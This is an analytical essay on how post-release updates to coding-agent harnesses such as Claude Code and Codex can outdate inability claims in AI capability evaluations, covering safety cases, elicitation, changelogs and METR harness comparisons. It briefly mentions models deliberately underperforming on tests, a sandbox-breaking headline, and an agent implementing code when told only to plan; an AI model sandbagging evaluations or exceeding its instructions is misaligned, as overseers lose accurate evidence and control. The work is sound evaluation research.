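# How product updates after release outdate an AI model's capability evaluations

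## What an inability claim says when a model is released

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as help someone design a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. If the model does badly enough, the company argues that release is acceptable because the model lacks the ability. An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing, whatever its inclinations or safeguards. After release, the company keeps improving the products in which customers use the model, often without changing the model itself. Some of those improvements let the same model do longer and harder work, while the test results stay as they were on release day.

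### The model and the software around it

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer fixes by training. On its own, it takes in text or images and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells to programmers, can do both because Anthropic has written software around the model. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code why a website's login page fails. The software sends the model the question, some standing instructions and a list of tools for reading files, searching the project and running commands. The model outputs a command. The software runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, perhaps a hundred times, until the model writes that it has finished.

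That software is the harness, which some authors call a scaffold. It includes the instructions, the tools, the loop, any method for handling a job's history when it grows too long for the model to take in at once, and any notes the agent keeps between jobs. A score on a task like the login page depends on both the model and the harness. Customers work in the shipped harness, here Claude Code as Anthropic distributes it. Evaluators may also test the model there, or they may write their own harness suited to running hundreds of test tasks. A product update is a change to the shipped harness after release that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

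To get a model's best performance, evaluators reword the instructions, add tools, rewrite the loop that runs the model, and sometimes train a copy of the model further on sample tasks. This work is called elicitation. If evaluators did little of it, a low score is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

A developer's own policy sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has to put stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for abilities relating to the synthesis of existing weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence, explains CB-2 as the point where a model would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon demands. The developer publishes its tests and its verdict on each threshold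 in a system card released with the model.

A system card is mostly a record of tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case, by contrast, as an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already write them. The writer starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to persuade the reader otherwise. A complete case has an objective (say, a limit on the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. A later product update can take the system outside that scope, since a case for one set-up does not automatically cover another. Critics think the method creates false confidence because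 an adequate case is so hard to write and check, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work.

### An inability argument for hacking, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for offensive hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to think that a system will not do something. They distinguish it from control arguments, which rely on the safeguards around the model, and trustworthiness arguments, which rely on the system behaving well consistently even if it has the ability.

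Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When a Fable user asks for exploit code, a screening program blocks the request and an older model answers instead, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because of this safeguard, a user who fails to get exploit code from Fable learns nothing about whether the underlying model can write it. An inability claim about this model would have to hold for Mythos with every filter off.

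The template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. No evaluation tests that claim directly, so Goemans and colleagues split it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check.

Goemans and colleagues begin with threat models, which they call risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and the worry is that the system raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". They advise developers to examine at least the easiest threat models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ones. This assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, which is not always true. Because nobody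 can list kinds of attack that have not yet been seen, the template also includes monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case and another for taking the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may occur before the monitors can react, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Evaluators cannot have a novice attack a real power station, so they need proxy tasks, which are safe exercises where performance correlates with performance in a real attack. The template has two sets of these tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, so grading only requires checking whether the player has the string. Each set also needs a pass mark. Evaluators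 would ideally watch non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only internet search, then set the mark at the score where the system starts to give an attacker practical help. However, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the system happens to fail, and scores on separate tasks may understate what someone can do by combining the skills.

In the test that follows, evaluators can watch people use the system through a chat window or let it work as an agent, alone or with hints. Goemans and colleagues want the agent test as a separate item because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might be more capable than the attacker using the model through chat. With Claude Code, the attacker would not need to build an agent.

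If the system scores below the pass mark on both sets, the developer can argue that it fails the proxy tasks and so cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level, which means this threat model is of no concern. If the same is true of the other threat models and the provisions for novel attacks hold up, the developer can conclude that the cyber risk is acceptable. Each step depends on a supporting assumption. The most important one for product updates supports the step from "the system scored low" to "the system cannot", where Goemans and colleagues require the developer to show that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model.

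A model may score low because it deliberately underperforms, though this was considered hypothetical for the models of 2024. Usually, the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw out its capabilities. How hard they must try depends on the attacker they have in mind. Modest effort may be enough for a novice, but for a sophisticated group they should match the state of the art, with tools, an agent harness and further training on relevant data, any of which can improve performance dramatically. They should keep refining their methods on a separate set of practice tasks until the gains tail off, and ideally stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement.

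Limiting the claim to "known" enhancements weakens it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators follow public leaderboards of agents to see what enhancements other people are using, but they admit that this view is always imperfect because some actors keep their improvements to themselves. They therefore propose a conservative threshold, low enough that the system would still fall short of real danger after some improvement in the field. The revision protocol covers changes of context, such as a changing threat landscape. A better harness from the developer's own product team would fit the protocol, but Goemans and colleagues do not say how large an improvement should trigger it.

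### Three claims that one test result can serve

The word "cannot" hides a choice. Let *s(h)* be the share of the proxy tasks that a given model solves in harness *h*, and let *T* be the share at which the inability claim fails. A developer with a low score in hand might be claiming any of the following:

- (a) The model cannot do the dangerous thing in the tested harness: *s(h₀)* < *T*, where *h₀* is the harness the evaluators used.
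- (b) The model cannot do it in any harness available at release: *s(h)* < *T* for every *h* that exists on that day.
- (c) The model will not be able to do it in any harness during its time in use: *s(h)* < *T* for every *h* that appears before the developer retires the model.

The harnesses in (c) include those in (b), which include the tested one. So (c) implies (b) and (b) implies (a), but the reverse implications don't hold.

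In a hypothetical evaluation, a cybersecurity apprentice solves 20 of a developer's 40 exploitation tasks, and the new model solves 8 of them in the evaluators' own harness.

For (a), the developer has to show that the run was sound. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample of such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 8 out of 40 is about 10% to 35%, well below the apprentice's 50%. The developer should also state how many attempts and how much computing time the model had, because someone who can try each task ten times and see which attempt worked will do better than someone with a single try. With both requirements met, (a) is about as secure as an experimental finding can be.

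Claim (b) covers every harness that existed at the time, and the evaluators have tried only one. So they run the model in the shipped harness, where it solves 11 tasks, and in two public ones, where it does no better. They then spend three weeks tuning their own harness on practice tasks, and the score rises to 13, then stops at 14. Further attempts might raise the best score seen, but they can't prove that no better harness exists, which is why OpenAI describes the result of one-time elicitation as a lower bound on ability. The evaluators can report that the score stopped rising, and they can describe any advantage they had over the public, such as a copy of the model with further training on hacking tasks. If that copy also stalls at 14, ordinary users on release day probably couldn't get past 14 either.

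Nobody can run the test for (c), because some of the harnesses do not exist yet, so the developer needs a forecast. Buhl and colleagues sketch one way to include it. The scope of their sample safety case has a buffer for one year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, together with an allowance for further training. Once the real gains have used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. In the invented example, a buffer of four tasks would bring the expected best score to 18, still under 20. To defend the figure of four, the developer has to know how much harness improvements have added to earlier models' scores and how large a margin is enough.

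In this example, a product update seven months later gives the agent better tools and a way to split up its work, and with the same weights it solves 21 of the 40 tasks. Claim (a) still holds, because the model solved 8 in the old harness and presumably would again. Claim (c) is false. Whether (b) is true depends on the meaning of "available". If it covers only software that people were running on release day, (b) was true and remains true of that day. If it covers what a competent user could have assembled then from existing parts, and the update consists of such parts, the new score is evidence that (b) was false from the start and that the evaluators missed something.

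A decision to release a model needs more than (a), since customers will use the model for months in harnesses that the evaluators never tried. Yet most of the available evidence is for (a), and developers rarely explain how they get from (a) to the broader claim that a release requires. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports "no indication that [the model] can develop novel offensive capabilities" in hacking, but doesn't specify a harness or a period for that conclusion. The summary does mention Claude Code, as a setting in which Anthropic tested how the model behaves as an agent, including how often it refuses malicious requests. Those tests measure conduct, and a refusal would not show that the model is unable to do what was asked.

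### Which inability claims developers still made in late 2026

By November 2026 the leading developers had stopped making some inability claims and were making others with visible hesitation.

Anthropic no longer argued inability for known chemical and biological weapons. It treated Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as having CB-1 capabilities and relied on safeguards. It still denied that the model had CB-2 capabilities, arguing that it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1. That denial had become harder to make over the year. In the June card for *Claude Fable 5* and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, Anthropic called the CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System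 Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again denied CB-2 capabilities, with some uncertainty.

Anthropic kept the denial in its card for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi quotes from the exercise behind it. Of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Yet no report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging what was novel and which technical details mattered. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. The harness may therefore have caused some of the teams' difficulties. A product update can fix a harness without changing the model's weights,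 but it is less clear that an update would fix poor judgement.

thezvi agrees with the verdict on CB-2 but complains that nobody outside can tell what higher number would have reversed it. The complaint goes to the structure of the argument. Goemans and colleagues put a pass mark on each set of tasks, and without one there is no way to say how close an update has brought the model to the threshold.

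In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical cyber level, the top of its scale. That leaves no claim of inability in hacking for a product update to invalidate, so the safety argument has to rest on safeguards and restricted access. Anthropic, by contrast, still denied that Mythos 5.2 had reached its Tier 2, the ability to conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously while developing novel attacks and adapting to stay inside a network. Easier tests no longer gave this denial much support, because a test that a model nearly completes cannot show inability. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, Help Net Security reported, and thezvi considers another test, ExploitBench, essentially saturated. The denial has to depend instead on harder exercises and on Anthropic's judgement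 about what they leave out.

Anthropic's position on automated AI research was the most complicated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy has two ways to meet this threshold. Either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. Anthropic denied both for Claude Opus 5 in July, for Opus 5.5 in September, and again in the Mythos 5.2 card, where it noted that the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, one day after the date on that card, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to state that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

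Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible because the card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading; the policy applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. In effect, the company still denied that its newly released model was over the threshold but had stopped denying that its research programme was. thezvi rejects even the denial about the model, citing an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 re-runs of the statistical fit, the result was 2 or more. On those figures, Anthropic could say that the model was probably under the threshold, but hardly that it was clearly under it, and a modest gain from better tools for its own researchers might be enough to reach the threshold.

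Outside evidence pointed the same way but did not settle the question. The nonprofit evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Others cannot easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised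 a company report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

### The argument for establishing the claim again

The denials of CB-2 and of Tier 2 rest on tests from particular weeks, and customers will use the models in products that change after those weeks. The case for making developers start again each time has four premises:

1. The inability claim rests on tests in a particular harness.
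2. The shipped harness improves after release.
3. Improvements to the harness can raise performance on the tasks that matter to the claim.
4. When they may have done so, the old tests no longer support the claim.

Conclusion: the developer must re-establish the claim at each improvement.

Premise 4 does not weaken the support for claim (a), because the old tests still support a statement about the old harness. It does weaken the support for claim (c), which covers the model's whole time in use, but it does not show that the claim is false. If the invented update had taken the model from 14 tasks to 16, claim (c) would still have been true, but until somebody reran the tests, the developer's only justification for it would have been its buffer.

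The conclusion is also broader than premise 3. The premise is true if some kinds of harness improvement raise the relevant scores, but the conclusion covers every improvement, from a new memory system to a new colour scheme for the terminal. It follows only if each of them might have raised dangerous performance by enough to matter.

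## What changes in coding and computer-use products after release

The second premise, that the shipped harness improves after release, is the easiest of the four to check because the companies publish release notes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates and describes each listed version of Claude Code. Most entries cover things like scrolling and sign-in, which are unlikely to make a model more dangerous. A smaller number loosen limits on what the agent can access, how much it can keep in context, how much computing it spends on a problem, or how long it works before a person has to step in.

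### How each kind of update works

An agent can act only through the tools in its harness, so adding a tool expands what it can observe or do without changing the model's weights. Many tools are now connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that lets an outside service, such as Slack or a company's database, make its functions available to any agent that supports MCP.

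Screen control is also a tool. The harness takes a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at given coordinates or typed text, and the harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. This adds the most for programs that have buttons and menus but no interface for other software, because Claude Code could not operate them before. A new tool for searching files only saves it a few steps, since it can already search them with shell commands.

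The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because the harness resends the history at every step, a long job eventually fills the window. A larger window helps if the model can use it. The harness can also use compaction, in which the model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. This lets the agent work past the window's limit, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out. In February, Anthropic fixed a bug in which compaction dropped the fact that the agent was only supposed to be planning, so the agent started on the implementation. In March, it fixed another in which the main agent lost track of background subagents after compaction and could start duplicates.

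Subagents deal with the same limit by dividing the work. Suppose ten subagents each read 150,000 tokens of code and write a 1,000-token report. Together they read 1.5 million tokens, while the main agent reads only 10,000. They can also work at the same time, each in its own copy of the project so that they do not overwrite one another's files. Agents in a team can message each other as well as report to a leader. Using subagents takes extra tokens, and the main agent does not see whatever their reports omit. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), subagents in Claude Code could start their own subagents, in background chains up to five levels deep, and the model could write a script that directed dozens to hundreds of subagents.

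A memory feature lets an agent carry information from one session to the next. The agent saves notes to files as it works, and the harness gives the model an index of those notes at the start of later sessions. The notes might record which command builds the project, or that the obvious fix for a bug has already failed twice.

Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. A higher setting uses more tokens, costs more and lets the same weights do more computation on the same problem. A cap on the length of a single output also limits computation, because a model that reaches the cap has to stop partway through.

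In an ordinary session, the agent stops when the model finishes its turn. A scheduled run starts the agent again at a set time, and a background run lets it continue while the user does something else. Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats an instruction at intervals, for example checking a deployment every five minutes. The `/goal` command, which Anthropic added in May, keeps the agent working over multiple turns until a condition is met. Permission prompts also interrupt long jobs. In "auto mode", a classifier replaces these prompts, letting safe actions run and blocking risky ones. This doesn't change the model's ability, but it removes waits for approval that could keep the agent from finishing a job overnight.

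### Ten weeks of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and its successor, Opus 4.7, 70 days later on 16 April. No entry between those dates mentions new weights for Opus 4.6, though outsiders cannot verify that there were none. The table lists the main changes to Claude Code that could affect the model's performance there. Dates for rows that cover several versions come from Anthropic's weekly digest, and the other dates come from the changelog.

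| Date (2026) | Version | Change | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 2.1.32 | Opus 4.6 arrives, with automatic memory and, as an opt-in preview, teams of agents | Memory, division of work |
| 18 February | 2.1.46 | Connectors from a user's Claude account work in Claude Code | Tools |
| 19 February | 2.1.49 | Subagents can work in separate copies of a project; an agent can always run in the background | Division of work, unattended running |
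| 24 February | 2.1.51 | Tool results over 50,000 characters go to a file (previously over 100,000) | Context |
| 26 February | 2.1.59 | Automatic memory gets a command for managing it | Memory |
| 4 March | 2.1.68 | Default effort becomes medium on Max and Team plans | Effort |
| 7 March | 2.1.71 | `/loop` and scheduled prompts within a session | Unattended running |
| 13 March | 2.1.75 | Window of 1 million tokens by default on Max, Team and Enterprise plans | Context |
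| 17 March | 2.1.77 | Default output limit set at 64,000 tokens, with a maximum of 128,000 | Token budget |
| 19 March | 2.1.80 | Outside services can push messages into a session (preview) | Tools |
| 23–27 March | 2.1.83–85 | Auto mode (preview) | Unattended running |
| 30 March–3 April | 2.1.86–91 | Control of native apps from the terminal (preview) | Tools |
| 7 April | 2.1.94 | Default effort rises from medium to high for Team, Enterprise and API customers | Effort |
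| 9 April | 2.1.98 | Monitor tool feeds events from background programs into the conversation | Tools, unattended running |
| 14 April | 2.1.108 | The model can start built-in commands such as code review by itself | Tools |

By mid-April, Team customers were using a different harness from the one released with the model. It had a million-token context window by default, could rerun an instruction on a timer, and could watch a background process and react to events. So premise 2 is true for this model if "improves" means that the product gained abilities within weeks.

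Some rows are weaker evidence than they look. Teams of agents came out on the same day as the model, so evaluators could have tested them before release. Customers also had to switch them on, and Anthropic warned that they used a lot of tokens. The default effort level fell on 4 March and rose on 7 April, so for Team customers the second change may have done little more than reverse the first. Anthropic made a similar but smaller reversal with skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. It cut their descriptions to 250 characters in late March to save context, then allowed 1,536 in April. An update can make a product worse, so a harness does not get steadily stronger with each version.

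In another respect, the table understates the change, because a model stays in the product after its successor arrives. In a later edition of the changelog, Anthropic (2026) announced on 31 October that it would withdraw a faster version of its service for Opus 4.8 at the end of November. Customers had by then been using Opus 4.8 for five months, since its release on 28 May. Anthropic added subagents that start their own subagents about two weeks after that release.

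### The same pattern in Codex and Claude Cowork

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gained many of the same features that spring. *Codex CLI in 2026*, an independent summary of the official release notes, lists automated runs in separate copies of a project and the general release of subagents among the year's main changes. The summary was written on 27 March and covers only the first quarter.

The largest single update came on 16 April, when OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could see the screen and click and type with its own cursor, with several agents working on one Mac in parallel. The desktop app also got a browser, more than 90 plugins and a preview of memory. Codex could schedule future work for itself and automatically resume a task, "potentially across days or weeks". MacStories reported that these scheduled runs stay in one conversation thread and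 that the model can modify them. More than 3 million developers were using Codex each week, but computer use was at first available only on macOS and not in the EU or UK.

OpenAI presented all of this as a product release, without a new language model. The release did add an image model, gpt-image-1.5, which Codex can call to generate images. A tool may therefore be a separate model that the main model's evaluators never tested. This one makes mock-ups and raises little concern, but a harness could offer a specialised model for biology or for finding software flaws in the same way.

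Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, shows how quickly a computer-use product can develop around existing models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date its first preview to 12 January, when it ran on the user's own Mac and worked with local files. Anthropic added scheduled tasks on 25 February, a persistent thread that the user could direct from a phone on 17 March, and screen control on 23 March, all while Opus 4.6 was the newest Opus model. General release followed on 9 April. From 7 July, Cowork could run on Anthropic's servers and keep working after the user closed the laptop, and on 25 August its cloud version began to share memory with ordinary chats.

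A feature can be new to a product without being new to the model. Anthropic advertised better computer use when it launched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, five weeks before Cowork customers could let Claude click on anything. Its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, had already been operating web pages for months. Evaluators may therefore have tested a skill in their own harness well before the product offered it, in which case the update brings the product's harness closer to the one they tested. Whether an update outdates an inability claim depends on how the new product compares with the evaluators' harness, but release notes compare it only with the old product.

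### How fast the releases come

Claude Code was at version 2.1.50 on 20 February. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects release notes from many companies, first recorded version 2.1.326 on 17 November, 276 version numbers and 270 days later. Tech Dev Notes dates version 2.1.227 to 10 August (*Claude Code 2.1.227*, 2026) and version 2.1.268 to 10 September (*Claude Code*). The pace was therefore fairly even, at 1.0 version numbers a day up to 10 August, 1.3 over the next month and about 0.9 after that.

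Version numbers overstate the number of releases because Anthropic skips some numbers. The span of Opus 4.6, from 2.1.32 to 2.1.110, covers 79 version numbers, but the changelog has only 60 entries for it, on 42 different days. If Anthropic skipped numbers at the same rate for the rest of the year, the 276 numbers represent about 210 releases, or roughly three every four days. The later changelog has seven dated entries in the twelve days from 30 October to 10 November, which fits a pace somewhat below one a day.

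Many releases could not affect capability. The only change in version 2.1.109 was a rotating progress hint. On 25 February Anthropic shipped four versions that together fixed some crashes and display faults and gave more users access to Remote Control, which lets them follow a session from another device.

The relevant share can be roughly estimated from the five releases in the Opus 4.6 period whose numbers end in zero (2.1.50, 2.1.70, 2.1.80, 2.1.90 and 2.1.110). They contain 123 items. Eight of these change the agent's tools, context, effort, division of work or unattended running, for instance by letting outside services push messages into a session. Another eight repair or refine something the agent depends on, for instance by fixing a fault that made the model return empty replies after a tool search. The relevant share is therefore about 7%, or 13% if the repairs and refinements are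 included. Without them, about 25 of the 60 releases contain at least one relevant item. Another reader would classify some items a little differently, and five releases are a small sample, but the share is unlikely to rise from about a tenth to half.

Similarly, between 30 October and 10 November, Anthropic mostly changed permissions, billing and the controls that companies have over their employees' use. A few changes affected how the agent worked. One moved long-running requests to outside services into the background so that the agent could do other work. Another made the desktop and VS Code versions summarise long conversations when a user left them idle.

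A count of changelog items doesn't measure their importance. The million-token window and a new colour setting for the prompt bar each take up one line in the same release's changelog. A developer could dismiss the colour setting after reading one sentence, but could not tell from the release notes how much the larger window or the longer skill descriptions would add to a score on hacking tasks.

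A version number does not fully identify a harness. Anthropic controls some features through flags that the program fetches from the company's servers. On 6 November it gave customers a way to stop the program from fetching them, which leaves each flag at its built-in default. Two customers with the same version can therefore have different features. Defaults also vary by subscription and cloud provider, as with the April change in effort. To identify the harness used in a test, an evaluator has to record the flags, plan and settings as well as the version.

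### Three changes that arrive as one update

An update may contain a new harness, a new model behind the same product name, or a new default for a setting that customers could already change. Premise 2 describes only a new harness in the strict sense, but customers often get all three in the same download.

A new model can arrive with little notice. On 11 March, Anthropic changed the default Opus model for Claude Code customers on three cloud services from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6. On 9 November, the plain name "fable" in Claude Code came to mean Fable 5.2, and subscribers on individual plans who had saved Fable 5.1 as their choice moved to it immediately. These models have version numbers, so customers can look up the tests for each one. That is harder with GPT-5-Codex, because OpenAI wrote in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that its "underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated". The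 product name can stay the same while the weights change, and tests of an earlier snapshot are only indirect evidence about a later one. A new snapshot therefore needs its own tests, whether or not harness updates do.

Until the same March release, subagents on those cloud services that requested the current Opus, Sonnet or Haiku could silently get an older version. An evaluation of Claude Code with subagents there might therefore have measured a mixture of models, and the older ones could have lowered the score.

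Changes of default are different because the ability was already available. Customers could choose high effort before 7 April, and they could pay extra for Opus 4.6's million-token window before 13 March. Evaluators who tested with the largest window and the highest effort had already covered both. Those who tested only the defaults had run a test that was already narrower than claim (b), which concerns every harness available on release day. The effect of a new default also depends on the threat model. A skilled attacker will find the settings menu, but a novice may never open it, so a better default can help novices get more from the product without raising the best achievable score.

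It is hard to separate a new default from a new harness, because customers can write their own software. Claude Code already had a non-interactive mode in January, so a programmer could have used the computer's own scheduler to run it every hour, well before `/loop` existed. OpenAI similarly said that memory in Codex gives a level of quality "previously only possible through extensive custom instructions". Much of what a product team ships is a tidier version of something its more determined customers had already built, and the update makes it available to everyone. Such a feature bears on claim (b) as well as claim (c), because its parts were already available on release day.

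### Why memory is the hardest case

The updates described so far produce a new harness that an evaluator can obtain and test. But after an update adds memory, the agent keeps changing in different ways for each user.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a related argument about weights. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, so users get the same model that evaluators tested. Under continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the system. In the paper's example, a coding assistant passes its tests and then learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. Six months later, it has more knowledge of exploitation than it did when tested, although nobody intended that. The evaluation becomes less reliable over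 time because each interaction may move the model further from the version tested.

The Initiative expressly excludes memory. An assistant that recalls a user's name is looking it up, not changing its weights. This matters because someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The Initiative also thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for frontier models. It concludes that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next version.

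That conclusion is sound for a claim about weights but too generous for a claim about what an agent can do, because the agent's output depends on the text in the model's context, which memory changes. With memory, the share of proxy tasks solved, *s(h)*, becomes *s(h, m)*, where *m* is the accumulated notes. An evaluation that starts every task on a clean machine measures *s(h, ∅)*, the score with no notes. Claim (c) holds only if *s(h, m)* stays below the threshold *T* for every set of notes that any user's agent builds up, and each user has a different set.

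The invented model solved 14 of 40 tasks in the best harness its evaluators could build, and solving 20 would disprove the claim. After a month on similar problems, one customer's agent has notes on which tools work and which approaches fail, and it might solve 17. Another customer's agent has notes from web design, which make no difference. A third customer's agent has outdated notes and solves 12 because it keeps trying commands that no longer exist. Stale notes are a practical problem, and in March Anthropic added dates to Claude Code's memory files to help the model judge which ones were still fresh. The evaluators' score of 14 is correct for an agent with no history, but few regular users still have such an agent after a few months.

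How much notes can raise a score is uncertain. They are ordinary text, so a user could have pasted the same information into the first message, and a model that can't carry out a step won't learn how by reading that it failed last time. Space for notes is also limited. From 25 March, Claude Code loaded no more than 25 kilobytes of its memory index, roughly 4,000 words of English, though the index can point to further files. But a user has to know what to paste in, whereas an agent with memory can find out by trial and error over many sessions and keep what worked. This suits it to long jobs with many dead ends, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

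Evaluators can partly address this by writing the notes an expert would want the agent to have, or by letting it build up notes while practising on related tasks for a few weeks, and then testing it with those notes. Because the notes are files, evaluators can copy them beforehand and restore the copy after each attempt. This avoids a problem the Initiative raises about continual learning, that a system tested repeatedly would learn from the tests. Testing with notes would give a better estimate of *s(h, m)* for a well-prepared agent, but the estimate would be based on only a few sets of notes, and the ones that matter most may belong to a user whose files the evaluators will never see.

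Some of the Initiative's proposed remedies are easier to apply to an agent's notes than others. It suggests logging what a system learns after deployment, which is simple if the system learns by saving readable notes and the people keeping the log are allowed to read them. It also suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the state that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it if it drifts too far. But nobody has a good way to measure how far notes have moved a system from that state. One line with a working exploit might change an agent's hacking ability a great deal, while ten pages about a company's preferred fonts would not change it.

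Updates can change how memory works. Anthropic reported that on 10 July it replaced the daily summary in its chat products with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. A test that used notes in the old form would also have to allow for that change.

By November 2026, individual copies of Claude Code could also differ in their software. Claude Code supports "mods", extensions that can call its tools and start side jobs with the model, and Claude can write these mods itself. On 9 November, Anthropic changed the mods that Claude writes so that they switch on without the user's approval in auto mode and in the mode that skips permission prompts. An evaluator who downloads the same version as a customer will not get that customer's notes or any mods that Claude has written in the customer's copy.

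## How much a changed harness raises what the same model can do

The third premise is that a better harness can raise performance on the tasks that matter to an inability claim. To test it, researchers have to run the same weights on the same tasks in two harnesses. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results range from no detectable difference to a gap of 80 percentage points. Most of these results come from coding problems, research questions and puzzle games, and few come from tests of dangerous abilities.

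*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques applied to a model after its main training, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. Because the techniques help on different tasks, the paper converted their improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique lifts a score from 40% to 50%, and the same lift would otherwise have taken five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. These figures cover more than product updates, since some of the techniques change the model's weights through slight retraining. Developers have also since trained models to do some of what early harnesses supplied, such as reasoning step by step before answering, so the same techniques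 would probably add less to a 2026 model.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI put a lot of engineering into their coding products, which might help those products get more out of a model than a research harness does. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. ReAct and Triframe are the harnesses METR uses for most of its own measurements.

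ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Before each action, Triframe has one subagent advise on strategy, several propose actions, and several more compare the proposals, then carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex and Claude Code both use simple loops like ReAct's, but Codex has a more sophisticated tool for editing files, and Claude Code has subagents that search code or plan. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than the research harnesses do, and their makers tune them to their own models. METR had not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any one family of models.

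METR compared the models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In every harness, Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR then read transcripts of tasks where a product had done much worse than the research harness, and rescored some correct answers that the grading code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

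To test whether the differences could be chance, METR resampled its results at random many times and recalculated both time horizons each time, a method called the bootstrap. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages don't measure the size of a difference, and a real one could be too small to show up on these tasks. METR concluded only that the products don't make a "huge difference" to the time horizon. Its earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

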